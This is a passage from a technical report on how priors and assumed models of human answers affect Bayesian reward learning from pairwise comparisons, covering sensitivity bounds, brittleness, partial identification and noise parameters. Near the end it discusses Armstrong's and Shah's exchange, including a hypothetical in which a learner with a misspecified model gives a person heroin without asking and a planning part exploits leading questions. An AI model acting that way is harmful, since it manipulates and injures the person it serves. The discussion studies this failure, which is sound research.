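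The prior Q that causes this growth puts all its probability on the value that best fits the answers. Suppose a designer mixes 1% of such a prior, with all its probability on p = 0.8, into a flat one. After five answers, four of them for A, that 1% grows to 2.4%. With the same proportion of answers for A, it reaches 4.4% after 20 answers and 24% after 1,000. The total variation distance between the altered learner and the flat learner keeps growing. The W1 distance between them is 0.0034 at the start and 0.0024 after 1,000 answers, because by then the flat learner's posterior is also concentrated very close to p = 0.8.

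Gustafson and Wasserman prove that the sensitivity grows at the same rate even if priors that put all their probability on one point are ruled out and only a density-ratio class is allowed, where no prior differs much from the chosen one at any point. For example, a prior that is flat except for a 22% higher density within 0.01 of p = 0.8 is 0.0043 from the flat prior in total variation. If A's share stays at 80%, the posteriors are about 0.05 apart after some 730 answers, nearly 12 times as far as the priors. The distance then falls to 0.002 after 10,000 answers, because nearly all the probability is now inside the raised section, and raising all of it equally has no effect.

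More answers eventually remove this difference, as they should for two fixed priors. But the worst-case prior after 73,000 answers has a raised section a tenth as wide, which gives a magnification of about 113. The sensitivity grows without limit because the worst prior changes with the number of answers. The posteriors in this class never get more than about 0.05 apart, however many answers there are, so the growth comes from dividing by an ever smaller distance between the priors.

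Switching from one prior to another doesn't always matter more as comparisons accumulate. Every distance between the optimist and the pessimist in the table falls. Cvetković and Lie offer a lower bound in total variation as evidence of growing sensitivity, but that bound usually shrinks towards zero with more comparisons.

### A nearby prior that never recovers

The 1% example was harmless when measured in W1, but Sprungk constructs another in which the W1 magnification also grows without limit, for instance with a flat prior and a true p of 0.8.

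1. Take all the prior probability between 0.79 and 0.81, which is 0.02, and move it to 0.79. The average distance moved is 0.01, so the altered prior is 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 from the flat one in W1.
2. Let the person go on answering forever. The flat learner's posterior closes in on 0.8.
3. The altered learner gives zero probability to every value strictly between 0.79 and 0.81, and no answer can change that. Its posterior closes in on 0.79, the best-fitting value that it allows.
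4. The limiting posteriors are 0.01 apart, which is 50 times the distance between the priors.

Halving the width of the interval doubles the magnification, so no single multiplier works for every nearby prior and every number of answers. The absolute error stays small, though. The altered learner predicts that she will choose A 79% of the time instead of 80%, a difference few designers would care about. Removing all of a flat prior's probability within r of the true value requires changing the prior by at least r² in W1. An error of δ in the prior can therefore move the limiting posterior by only about √δ, or 0.014 if δ is 0.0002.

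The same two priors are 0.02 apart in total variation, but their posteriors end up 1 apart, the maximum. The learner with the flat prior becomes certain that p is between 0.79 and 0.81, while the learner with the altered prior remains certain that it isn't.

This is consistent with the limit theorems, because the altered prior violates their conditions. Sprungk points out that the posterior converges to the truth only if the truth lies in the prior's support, and that an arbitrarily small change to the prior can remove the truth from that support.

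Suppose instead that the designer moves only 99% of the probability and leaves 1% spread over the interval. The altered learner will eventually reach 0.8, but it takes about 18,000 answers before it gives the interval more probability than it gives 0.79. With enough answers, a learner can reach the truth from any prior that has the truth in its support, but no single number of answers is enough for all such priors within a given distance of the flat one.

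The effect is small with few answers. After five answers, the flat and altered learners (with all the probability moved) are 0.0005 apart in W1, about 2.5 times their original distance, and after twenty they are 0.0009 apart. The altered learner puts 88% of its probability on exactly 0.79 only after 10,000 answers. The optimist and the pessimist are still 0.12 apart after twenty comparisons, so a designer with that many has much more reason to worry about that difference.

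Owhadi and Scovel (2014), in *Qualitative Robustness in Bayesian Inference*, study how posteriors vary with the data, in the limit of infinite data. They find that posteriors are not robust to small changes in the prior measured in total variation, but are robust to changes measured in Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is because the divergence of the altered prior from the flat one, KL(flat‖altered), is infinite if the altered prior removes all probability from the interval, and about 0.09 if 1% remains. A limit on this divergence therefore excludes the priors that more data can never correct.

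Owhadi and Scovel also show that an assumption commonly used to prove convergence to the truth can be used to prove this lack of robustness. The same convergence that leads one learner to the true value can lead a learner whose prior excludes that value to a wrong one.

### Alternatives that somebody might hold

A designer wouldn't propose a prior with a gap around the truth, so Gustafson and Wasserman look for classes of alternatives in which the sensitivity falls as data accumulate, but that are still broad enough to reveal real problems. Restricting the alternatives to normal distributions isn't enough by itself, because a very narrow normal distribution mixed into the prior acts like a single point, and the sensitivity still grows.

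Gustafson and Wasserman's preferred method multiplies the density of the prior P by a small power of Q/P, where Q is an alternative prior, and measures the change with Kullback–Leibler divergence or a related divergence. The sensitivity is the variance of ln(Q/P) under the posterior divided by its variance under the prior. For a normal prior, n normal measurements and alternatives from the whole normal family, the sensitivity falls at the rate 1/n. They conjecture that the same rate holds for all regular models and priors.

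In the running example, repeatedly multiplying the flat prior, Beta(1,1), by a small power of Q/P gradually turns it into the optimist's Beta(4,1) or the pessimist's Beta(1,4).

| Direction in which the flat prior changes | Sensitivity after 5 answers | Sensitivity after 20 answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Towards the optimist | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Towards the pessimist | 0.49 | 0.17 |

All four figures are below 1, so the answers reduce the effect of the change in either direction. Sensitivity is higher in the pessimist's direction because that direction conflicts with what she said.

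When the data conflict with the prior, the sensitivity can exceed 1 even with reasonable alternative priors. In Gustafson and Wasserman's normal example, the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each measurement has a standard deviation of 1. The sensitivity is 0.17 if five measurements average 0, and 3.77 if they average 4. With twenty measurements averaging 4, it is still 1.40. So a designer who gets surprising answers can't assume that twenty of them are enough to make the choice of prior unimportant.

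The method can also measure sensitivity for each unknown separately, whereas 1/Z gives every unknown the same score. In an example with two correlated unknowns and five observations, the posterior for one has a sensitivity of 0.314 to its own prior and 0.077 to the other's. For a robot with several feature weights, such figures could show whether its estimate of how far to stay from people depends on its prior about laptops. Gustafson and Wasserman consider checking one unknown's dependence on another's prior the most important use, since analysts usually have less reliable priors for the quantities that don't interest them.

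### Bayesian brittleness

The most pessimistic results are about models that are slightly wrong. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) write in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* that Bayesian methods are robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite, but could be generically brittle when the data are continuous and the analyst has only finite information about their distribution. Brittle here means that arbitrarily small changes can produce almost any conclusion.

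Suppose a person moves a slider to show how much she prefers A, and the app records its position so finely that each position has a probability of at most 0.5%, whatever her preference. The designer accepts that the model of how positions depend on preferences could be wrong by up to 1% in total variation. An adversary can pick any small range of preferences and change the model so that the recorded position has zero probability under every preference outside that range. This changes the model by at most 0.5% for each preference, which is within the tolerance. By Bayes' rule, the posterior then lies entirely within that range.

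The theorem is in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013), by the same three authors. In Sprungk's simplified version, for every tolerance there is a recording precision beyond which the posterior average of a quantity can take essentially any value that the prior allows. Collecting more data doesn't help. Their other main result is just as severe, but it concerns priors that match on finitely many facts. Such priors can be very far apart, so the result doesn't contradict the stability theorems for nearby priors.

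Errors in the model matter much less for a single choice between A and B than for a slider position. If the model can be wrong by one percentage point for each answer, and the answers stay independent, the true chance of an A when p is 0.7 might be 0.69 or 0.71. That changes the likelihood of 16 As in 20 answers by about 10%, which is too little to overturn the conclusion that she prefers A.

The result changes if the tolerance applies to the whole series of answers at once. No value of p gives a particular series of 16 As and 4 Bs a probability above 0.0045%. An adversary who can change the distribution over series by that much could make the observed series impossible for every p above 0.5, and the learner would become certain that the person doesn't prefer A. After five answers, the adversary would need a change of 8.2% to do the same. More answers therefore make the learner easier to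 mislead in this sense, which fits Owhadi and colleagues' view that learning and robustness conflict. But the adversary's model is hard to believe, because it implies that people who prefer A can produce almost any series of 20 answers except the one this person gave.

Sprungk replies that the brittleness depends on how one measures the model's error. Owhadi and colleagues' measure takes the worst case over preferences but averages over possible data, so a model can count as nearly right while being completely wrong about the data the learner received. Sprungk proposes taking the worst case over the data and averaging over preferences instead. The total variation distance between the posteriors is then at most the error divided by the evidence, so the posterior is stable again.

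This explains the disagreement, but the practical difficulty remains. Before scaling, the evidence for those 20 answers under a flat prior is about 1 in 100,000, so the bound is informative only if the error in the model's probability for that exact series, averaged over the prior, is smaller than that. Nobody could check whether the error is that small by observing how often people give the series. A designer has to justify it with assumptions about how people answer, for example that their answers are independent and that the probability of each answer depends only on the reward difference.

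## What comparisons leave undetermined

The optimist and the pessimist disagree about one number, and every answer about styles A and B is evidence about that number, so their posteriors move closer together. In a model with several unknowns, two learners can also disagree about something that none of the answers give evidence about. This is partial identification, which means that even unlimited answers of the kind collected would leave several reward functions possible. More answers of the same kind don't remove such a disagreement, and they can create one between learners who initially agreed.

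### Constants, scales and missing features

Comparisons can't reveal a constant added to every reward, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only reward differences. Suppose a learner starts with independent normal priors for the rewards of three styles, A, B and C, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Its belief about the average of the three rewards is then normal with a standard deviation of 0.58, and no number of comparisons changes that belief.

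The assistant can pick the best of the three styles without knowing the missing constant, but it needs the constant to decide whether to write to her at all, because comparing styles can't show whether even the best email is worth reading. Ratings can help because, as Goldberger and Rudi point out, they carry information about the average value of a set of items, while comparisons don't. But learning the average reduces the uncertainty about every item without helping to rank them, so a method that rewards any reduction in uncertainty will collect too many ratings. Goldberger and Rudi report making this mistake themselves.

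If a person only compares replies to the same request, her answers can't show whether she values a good poem more than a good summary, because the values of the replies to each request include their own unknown constant. Pukdee and colleagues prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model recovers the true preference probabilities when those probabilities have the Bradley–Terry form, but their guarantee covers only the kinds of pairs that people actually compare.

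Comparisons may also leave the scale of the rewards undetermined. If the person always picks the option with the higher reward, doubling every reward leaves her answers unchanged. In the Bradley–Terry model, the learner can infer the scale from her inconsistencies if it knows how noisy her answers are.

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, which weights remain undetermined depends on the questions the designer asks. A feature drops out of the reward difference if the options never differ on it. For example, if both robot movements in every pair keep the coffee cup equally upright, the answers carry no information about how much the person cares about spills. The answers also can't separate the weights of features that always change together. If each reply that is one unit more honest is also one unit less kind, the person's answers reveal only the difference between the two weights.

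Comparisons can leave a large part of a model undetermined. Brown and colleagues' Atari system had 66 comparisons for 64 weights, but the comparisons all involved the same 12 recordings, whose differences span at most 11 independent directions. The weights could therefore change in at least 53 independent directions without affecting the probability of any of the 66 answers. The system's inferences about those directions came from its prior, which may partly explain why it overestimated the policy that never released the ball.

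### Where the prior stays in charge

Split the unknowns into an identified part θ, which determines the probability of every possible answer, and the rest, η. Any prior over both can be written as π(θ) π(η | θ), a prior for θ times a conditional prior for η given θ. The likelihood depends only on θ, so Bayes' rule gives

posterior(θ, η | D) = [L(D | θ) π(θ) / Z] × π(η | θ) = posterior(θ | D) × π(η | θ)

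The answers update the first factor and leave the second unchanged. Once the learner knows θ, its posterior for η is the same as its prior for η given that value of θ.

*Bayesian identifiability* (San Martín and González, 2010) collects conflicting remarks about this result. Dennis Lindley wrote in 1971 that a lack of identification "causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach". Joseph Kadane wrote a few years later that identification is a property of the likelihood, so it is the same for Bayesians as for everyone else. Both are right, because Bayes' rule still produces a posterior if the prior is proper, but it can't extract information that the answers don't contain. According to *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* (Poirier, 1998), the consequence is that some quantities have identical prior and posterior distributions.

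A designer can't tell from the posterior alone whether the data informed it. *How to think about "identifiability" in Bayesian inference?* (2014), a post on a statistics blog, gives the example of a probability with a Beta(2,2) prior and data that have no bearing on it. The posterior is also Beta(2,2), which looks reasonable on its own.

### Honesty and kindness

Two learners estimate the weight a person gives to honesty and to kindness in an assistant's replies. Both use a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1 for each weight. Their priors differ only in the correlation between the weights, which is +0.5 for one learner, meaning that people who value honesty more tend to value kindness more, and −0.5 for the other, meaning that they tend to value it less.

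The person now compares pairs of replies that differ by one unit of honesty and are equally kind. The two learners have the same prior for honesty and the same likelihood, so their estimates of the honesty weight always agree. Each learner estimates the kindness weight by multiplying its honesty estimate by its own correlation. The figures below follow from the two priors and the Bradley–Terry model.

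| Answers so far | Honesty estimate, both learners | Kindness estimate, correlation +0.5 | Kindness estimate, correlation −0.5 | W1 between beliefs about kindness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One, for the more honest reply | 0.41 | 0.21 | −0.21 | 0.41 |
| Five, all for the more honest reply | 1.24 | 0.62 | −0.62 | 1.24 |
| Enough to fix the honesty weight at 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

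The learners had the same beliefs about kindness before she answered anything. Once her answers have fixed the honesty weight at 2, their beliefs about kindness are normal distributions with means of +1 and −1 and a variance of 0.75. W1 between them is 2, and further answers about honesty don't change it. The dilation in the email example has the same cause, an unknown link between two tastes.

The disagreement affects how the learners judge replies. Suppose a reply is one unit less honest than another and three units kinder. The learner with the positive correlation predicts that it is better by 1, and the other predicts that it is worse by 5. But they make identical predictions about every comparison that varies only honesty, so their accuracy on those comparisons can't show which of them is right.

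A designer who compared the two priors one weight at a time would have found no difference. Comparing one learner's prior for kindness with its posterior is also misleading. The mean has moved from 0 to 1 and the standard deviation has fallen from 1 to 0.87, so the learner seems to have learned about kindness from her answers, but the whole change came from the assumed correlation. For the learner with the positive correlation, Poirier's result implies that her answers leave the distribution of the kindness weight minus half the honesty weight unchanged.

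Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, treat this kind of indirect updating as an advantage of the Bayesian approach, since data can be informative about an unidentified quantity if the prior links it to an identified one. This is reasonable when the designer has good grounds for the link, such as earlier answers from many similar people. But they also show that in models with a fixed, finite number of unknowns, only a degenerate prior can fully identify such a quantity, such as a prior that assumes the two weights here are always equal. They call identification obtained this way completely artificial.

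In this example, the solution is to ask about replies that differ in kindness. How a learner can find such questions itself is part of the problem of choosing what to ask.

### When every answer is the same

A run of identical answers causes a related problem even with a single unknown. Suppose a person compares A and B five times and chooses A every time. The likelihood of a reward difference u is σ(u)⁵, where σ is the logistic function. It is 78% at a difference of 3, 97% at 5 and almost 100% at 10. It keeps rising towards 100% without reaching a maximum, so the best-fitting preference is infinitely strong.

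A flat prior on the reward difference gives no proper posterior, because the posterior would have to be proportional to σ(u)⁵ and the area under that curve is infinite. The Haldane prior on p is the same prior on a different scale, so it fails too. Poirier warns more generally that improper priors can lead to improper posteriors.

A normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation s always gives a proper posterior. If s is large, the five answers remove nearly all of the negative half of the prior and leave most of the positive half as it was. What remains is close to half a normal distribution, whose mean is s√(2/π), or about 0.8s. For smaller s the mean is a larger multiple of s, because the answers also make weak preferences for A less likely. Numerical integration gives these results after five As:

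| Standard deviation of the prior | Estimated reward difference | Predicted chance that she chooses A next time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.2 | 75% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 92% |
| 10 | 9.3 | 98% |
| 100 | 81 | 99.8% |

Her answers show that she probably prefers A, but the prior determines the estimated strength of that preference. A wide prior, which a designer might choose out of caution, produces the most extreme estimate here. The two original learners estimate finite reward differences, 2.72 for the optimist and 0.45 for the pessimist, because neither of their Beta priors puts much probability on extreme values.

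This matters if using style A means giving up something else, such as useful detail, but not if the assistant only chooses between A and B. A learner with s = 1 would sacrifice up to 1.2 units of reward elsewhere to use style A, and one with s = 10 would sacrifice up to 9.3.

Strictly speaking, the reward difference is identified here, since unlimited answers would determine it. But it is weakly identified in the sense that *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?* suggests, because it becomes unidentified as a scale in the model, here s, grows without limit. A single answer for B would fix this, because the likelihood would then peak at a difference of about 1.6.

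If one set of feature weights correctly predicts every answer, multiplying those weights by ten makes all the answers even more probable, so the comparisons put no upper limit on the weights. Such a set is likely to exist when there are few comparisons and many features. Brown and colleagues avoided this problem by considering only weight vectors of length one, which also fixed the strength of the preferences in advance.

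### Gaps that don't affect the best policy

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out what unlimited data of several kinds would still leave undetermined about an agent's reward function. The agent moves through a series of states, and the reward for each step can depend on the state before it, the action taken and the state after it. A trajectory is a complete course of behavior, and its value is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor γ per step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

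A type of data can be treated as a function that turns a reward function into observations. If two reward functions produce the same observations, the data can't distinguish them. This ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if reward functions that produce the same observations also lead to the same result, such as the same optimal policies.

For comparisons of whole trajectories from the starting states, the main gap is a more elaborate version of the added constant, called potential shaping:

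1. Give every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s).
2. For each step from s to s′, add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward.
3. Add up the changes along a trajectory. Each state's number enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except −Φ at the starting state.
4. If Φ has the same value at all the starting states, every trajectory's value changes by the same amount, and no comparison is affected.

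The learner can't tell whether a person values a coffee's arrival at the table or each bit of progress towards it, if the total rewards match. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when answers follow the Bradley–Terry model with a known noise level, comparisons leave undetermined only how reward is spread along the way and the rewards of steps that the agent can never reach. Neither changes which policies are best in the environment where the learner collected its data.

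If the person can also compare fragments of trajectories, including a single step against an empty fragment, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every step that can occur. The empty fragment has a value of zero, which fixes the constant.

A person who never makes mistakes reveals less about her values than one who sometimes does. Her answers give only the order of the outcomes, which isn't enough to choose between actions with uncertain results. Suppose she ranks three outcomes as best, middling and worst. Their rewards could be 3, 2 and 0, in which case getting the middling outcome for sure is better than a coin flip between the other two, which is worth 1.5 on average. They could also be 3, 1 and 0, in which case the coin flip is better. Noisy answers would distinguish the two cases, because how often she makes mistakes depends on the difference in reward between the outcomes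 she is comparing. This relies on the noise following the Bradley–Terry model, and Skalse and colleagues note that many other kinds of noise don't provide the same information.

Gaps in what the data reveal about a reward can be harmless until the environment changes. Suppose a robot that hurries spills the coffee 10% of the time, and the learner sees only an expert's choices, which depend on the average reward for hurrying. An average of 1 could mean a reward of 1 whether or not the coffee spills, or a reward of 2 for a clean delivery and −8 for a spill. If a new floor raises the chance of a spill to 50%, the average stays at 1 in the first case but falls to −3 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that for data like these, the learned reward could assign any average value to actions whose consequences have changed.

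Comparisons avoid that failure, since the person can judge a trajectory with a spill against one without. But they carry no information about steps that were impossible in the original environment. If all the doors were locked when she answered, the robot's beliefs about going through them come from its prior.

These theorems assume that she compares every possible pair of trajectories an unlimited number of times, so they describe the least ambiguity that a kind of data can leave. The two learners disagree about kindness because of the choice of questions, and their disagreement would vanish under that assumption. Skalse and colleagues leave small datasets to future work.

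Whether a gap is harmless also depends on what the learned reward is for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between learning a reward function to imitate someone and learning it to understand what she wants. Any reward function that produces the right behavior is enough for imitation, but not for finding out whether she values the progress or the arrival.

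### A range over the part that answers can't change

Economists often face partial identification when they estimate how an economy responds to a shock such as a change in interest rates. Giacomini and Kitagawa (2020), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, propose using a set of priors for such models. They call π(θ) the revisable part of the prior and π(η | θ) the unrevisable part. The analyst chooses a single π(θ) and updates it as usual, but allows every π(η | θ) consistent with θ and with any restrictions they have imposed.

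Each value of θ leaves a set of possible values for the quantity of interest, called the identified set. The results are then simple to compute from the posterior for θ:

- The lowest posterior probability of a claim is the probability that the whole identified set satisfies it.
- The highest is the probability that at least one point in the identified set satisfies it.
- For a single number, the posterior means run from the average lower end of the identified set to the average upper end.

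In the honesty example, θ is the honesty weight. Both learners belong to the class because they share a prior for honesty and differ only in how they link kindness to it. If nothing limits the kindness weight, its identified set is the whole number line. The probability that she values kindness positively can then be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and the mean of the kindness weight can be any number. The learner with the positive correlation puts that probability at 88% and the other learner puts it at 12%, but the method shows that neither figure is based on her answers.

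Giacomini and Kitagawa also suggest a measure of how much a particular unrevisable prior contributes. The measure is one minus the ratio of the width of that prior's credible interval to the width of the interval that holds for every prior in the class. If the designer limits the kindness weight to between −3 and 3, the 90% interval of the learner with the positive correlation is about 2.8 wide and the interval for the whole class is 6 wide. The measure is then about 0.54.

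The method is more informative when the answers limit the missing quantity without fixing it. Suppose each reply loses as much kindness as it gains in honesty, and the designer knows both weights lie between 0 and 3. If the honesty weight exceeds the kindness weight by 2, the kindness weight must lie between 0 and 1. If the two are equal, it can be anywhere from 0 to 3. For a learner that gives each case a probability of 50%, the posterior mean of the kindness weight can be anywhere from 0 to 2, depending on the part of the prior that the answers cannot revise. Whatever that part is, the probability that the kindness weight is at most 1 is at least 50%.

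Economists have used this method to show that some conclusions depended more on the prior than on the data. Giacomini and Kitagawa apply it to a standard model of monetary policy, and all their 90% robust intervals for the responses they report include zero. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026), which develops faster computations for models of this type, notes that in some applications much of the apparent information in standard posteriors came from the conditional prior. This report has no comparable evidence for preference learning, although the same algebra applies.

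The full class includes conditional priors that put all their probability on one end of the identified set, which few people would defend. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig, in *Estimation Under Ambiguity*, use a narrower class of priors close to a benchmark. Similarly, if a designer in the honesty example allowed only correlations between −0.5 and +0.5 and left the rest of the prior unchanged, the kindness estimates would fall between −1 and 1.

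*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) uses the full class to choose a policy. For each θ, it finds a policy's worst loss within the identified set, then averages these worst losses over the posterior. This rule is sensitive to a constant term in the loss, so the paper also considers regret, which measures how much worse a policy does than the best one available. Regret also suits a learner that relies on comparisons, because an unknown constant added to every option's reward cancels out.

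Giacomini and Kitagawa take the revisable prior as given because its influence disappears in large samples, but after five comparisons it still has influence. The optimist and the pessimist differ only in the revisable part, so the method would hold either prior fixed and give a single value for p, 0.8 or 0.5, rather than a range. A designer with few comparisons has to vary both parts of the prior.

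## The prior and the assumed model of how people answer

So far the optimist and the pessimist have disagreed about what the person likes but agreed about how her likes produce her answers. The likelihood expresses this shared belief, which is an assumption just as the prior is. The posterior can be sensitive to the likelihood too, and we can test this by changing the likelihood, keeping the prior and the answers fixed, and seeing how far the posterior moves.

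The two kinds of sensitivity respond differently to more data. Suppose an app records the opposite of the person's choice 5% of the time. Two learners start with the same flat prior, but only one accounts for the errors. After four recorded answers for A and one for B, Bayes' rule gives an expected p of 0.729 for the learner that accounts for them and 0.714 for the other. That gap of 0.014 is much smaller than the gap of 0.3 between the optimist and the pessimist after five answers. But if 80% of the recorded answers continue to favor A, the gap due to the recording errors grows to 0.033 and stays there. The gap due to the priors falls below 0.033 after about 85 answers, and from then on the likelihood matters more than the prior in this example.

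### The noise parameter

Many versions of the Bradley–Terry model include a number β for how consistently people choose the better option:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

At β = 0 the person picks at random, and at a very high β she almost always picks the option with the higher reward. The earlier examples set β to 1. AI researchers call this model of choice Boltzmann rationality. According to Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, designers typically treat β as a constant. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to train language models on people's comparisons.)

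The formula contains β and the rewards only as a product. If the prior for the reward difference is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation s, then β times the difference has standard deviation βs, and the predicted answers depend only on βs. A learner with β = 3 and s = 1 therefore gives every possible series of answers the same probability as a learner with β = 1 and s = 3. The two have the same evidence Z, so no comparisons can favor one over the other.

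The two learners still infer different rewards. After five answers for A, both predict a 92% chance that she chooses A next, but the learner with the wide prior estimates that A is better by 3.4, and the learner with the high β estimates 1.1. If using style A reduces something else she values by 2 units, the first learner will use it and the second won't.

Comparisons can reveal changes in β. If the log of her odds of choosing A is 2 in the morning and 1 late at night, and her values haven't changed, then β has halved. To find the absolute level of β, the designer needs a pair of options whose difference in reward is already known.

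Horter and colleagues let β vary from answer to answer. A language model estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the answer, and they set β to the logistic function of k(θ − D), where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. An answer that looks biased gets a β near zero and hardly affects the learned reward. They tested this on questions designed to elicit biases, with simulated labels that marked the biased response as preferred three times out of four. They report that the resulting models chose the unbiased response more often than models trained without the adjustment.

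Lowering β can weaken the evidence an answer provides but cannot reverse its direction. In a well-known psychology experiment, people read about an outspoken philosophy graduate called Linda, and most judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. That cannot be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Under any positive β, the better option is more likely to be chosen, so a consistent majority for the worse option counts as evidence that it is better. Modeling that majority as a bias would require a negative β or a different rule for turning values into answers.

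### Whether a prior over preferences is enough

The researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that a prior over human preferences is of little use, because almost the whole problem lies in how to update it. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so a learner needs assumptions that connect them to behavior. In one of his examples, a customer keeps ordering the same hot pot and recommends it to friends, which is good evidence that the customer likes it. If the customer owes money to the mobster who owns the restaurant, the same behavior is hardly evidence. A prior over dishes gives the learner no reason to treat these two cases differently.

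Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) give a more formal argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They define a planner as the rule that turns a person's reward function into behavior. They assume the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observations can't help.

1. Any reward function fits any behavior. To see this, take a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behavior.
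2. The likelihood of the behavior given a reward function R is a sum over planners, Σ P(behavior | R, planner) P(planner). It is undefined until the learner has a prior over planners.
3. An obvious choice is a prior that favors simple pairs of planner and reward function, where simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Every pair that fits can generate the behavior, so none can be much simpler than the behavior itself.
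4. Some absurd pairs come close to that minimum. One combines the planner from step 1 with a reward of zero for everything. Another assumes that the person maximizes immediate reward and gives a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else.
5. A plausible pair has to separate her values from her biases, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue takes a longer program.
6. Reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behavior unchanged and adds little to the program. The reversed pair describes someone who wants the opposite and systematically fails to get it.

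They also apply an earlier theorem to show how badly a machine could do because of this ignorance. Whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest possible regret.

Steps 3 to 6 depend on the programming language, because in some languages the plausible pair has the shortest program of all. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call these results semi-formal and claim them only for "reasonable" languages. The reversed pair also seems to be a smaller problem than the absurd ones. If its program is ten bits longer than the plausible pair's, a simplicity prior that halves the probability for each extra bit makes it 1,024 times less probable than the plausible pair. The absurd pairs, however, are favored by a simplicity prior.

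But no observation will change that factor of 1,024. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with two physical theories that make identical predictions, whose relative probability also never changes. A physicist can ignore the ratio and use either theory, but an assistant can't, because it would do opposite things under a reward function and its reverse.

The Bradley–Terry model has the same symmetry, since changing the signs of both β and the rewards leaves every probability unchanged. Suppose the optimist and the pessimist each allow a 10% chance that the person always gives the reverse of her sincere answer. Let p now be the chance that her sincere choice is A, and suppose that 80% of her answers are for A. Bayes' rule gives these results:

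| Answers | Pessimist's probability that she answers in reverse | Pessimist's estimate of p | Optimist's estimate of p | W1 between their beliefs about p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 49% | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 75% | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Unlimited | 88% | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.53 |

The pessimist's prior favored B, so it treats her answers for A as probably insincere. The two learners' predictions of her next answer converge, but their estimates of what she wants never do. If both had been certain that she was sincere, those estimates would have converged too.

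This supports Armstrong's claim that the link between values and behavior matters enormously, but not his claim that the prior over preferences is of little use. Both learners use the same update rule and have the same 10% doubt about her sincerity. They differ only in their priors over her preferences, and the doubt makes that difference permanent.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied by discussing cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person knows her own reward function and a machine tries to maximize it without being told what it is. The designer has to specify how rewards relate to behavior, and Bayes' rule then determines every update. Shah argued that such a machine can't gain by manipulating its own learning, because a Bayesian's expected posterior equals its prior. For example, before the first answer, the original pessimist gives A a 20% chance and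 B an 80% chance. Its estimate of p would be 1/3 after A and 1/6 after B. Weighted by those chances, the average is 0.2, the same as its initial estimate.

A machine with separate parts for planning and estimating can lack this protection. Its planning part may predict that a leading question will produce the answer A whatever the person wants, while its estimating part still treats that answer as evidence that she wants A. A single Bayesian learner can't be inconsistent in this way, because it uses the same model of her answers for both tasks.

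A fixed model of behavior also makes it possible to prove how large the error in the inferred rewards can be. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) derives bounds on the largest error for models such as Boltzmann rationality, based on how often the person visits each state. But it notes that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to estimate her own rewards perfectly, so the model leaves out people's limited ability to reason.

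Armstrong replied to Shah that a well-defined inference can still be badly wrong. Suppose a person would refuse heroin if asked, but would ask for more after receiving some. A learner that assumes she always knows her own reward function has to fit both facts, perhaps by inferring that heroin is bad if the machine asks first and good if it doesn't. Under that reward function, the best policy is to give her heroin without asking, even though no part of the machine has tricked another. Shah, who had been defending only the narrower point about manipulation, agreed that updating over all reward functions on the assumption that people are rational would be strange and probably unsafe.

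As Shah says, fixing a model of behavior makes the posterior well defined, but Armstrong is right that this doesn't make it accurate. Armstrong proposes a joint prior over reward functions and ways of behaving. The likelihood is then an average over part of that prior, as in step 2, so the boundary between prior and likelihood depends on what the designer holds fixed.

### The cost of a slightly wrong model

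No designer will have a perfect model of how people answer, so it matters whether small errors in the likelihood have small effects. Sprungk proves a bound for this case as well as for the prior. Let L be the assumed likelihood, scaled to a maximum of 1, and let L̃ be another likelihood that never exceeds 1. With the same prior and answers,

total variation between posteriors ≤ (1 / Z) × average of |ln L − ln L̃| under the prior

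His bound for a change of prior is (2 / Z) times the total variation between the priors, so both bounds grow as the answers become less probable. But the total variation between two priors is fixed before any answers arrive and can't exceed 1, whereas the gap between log-likelihoods can add up over successive answers and has no upper limit.

The app with 5% recording errors shows how loose the likelihood bound can be. With a flat prior and one recorded answer for A, the bound is 0.29 and the true distance is 0.025. After four answers for A and one for B, the bound is 1.4, which is uninformative, and the true distance is 0.07.

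In Wasserstein distance, the likelihood is easier to handle than the prior:

W1 between posteriors ≤ (1 / Z̃) × (m × G₁ + s × G₂)

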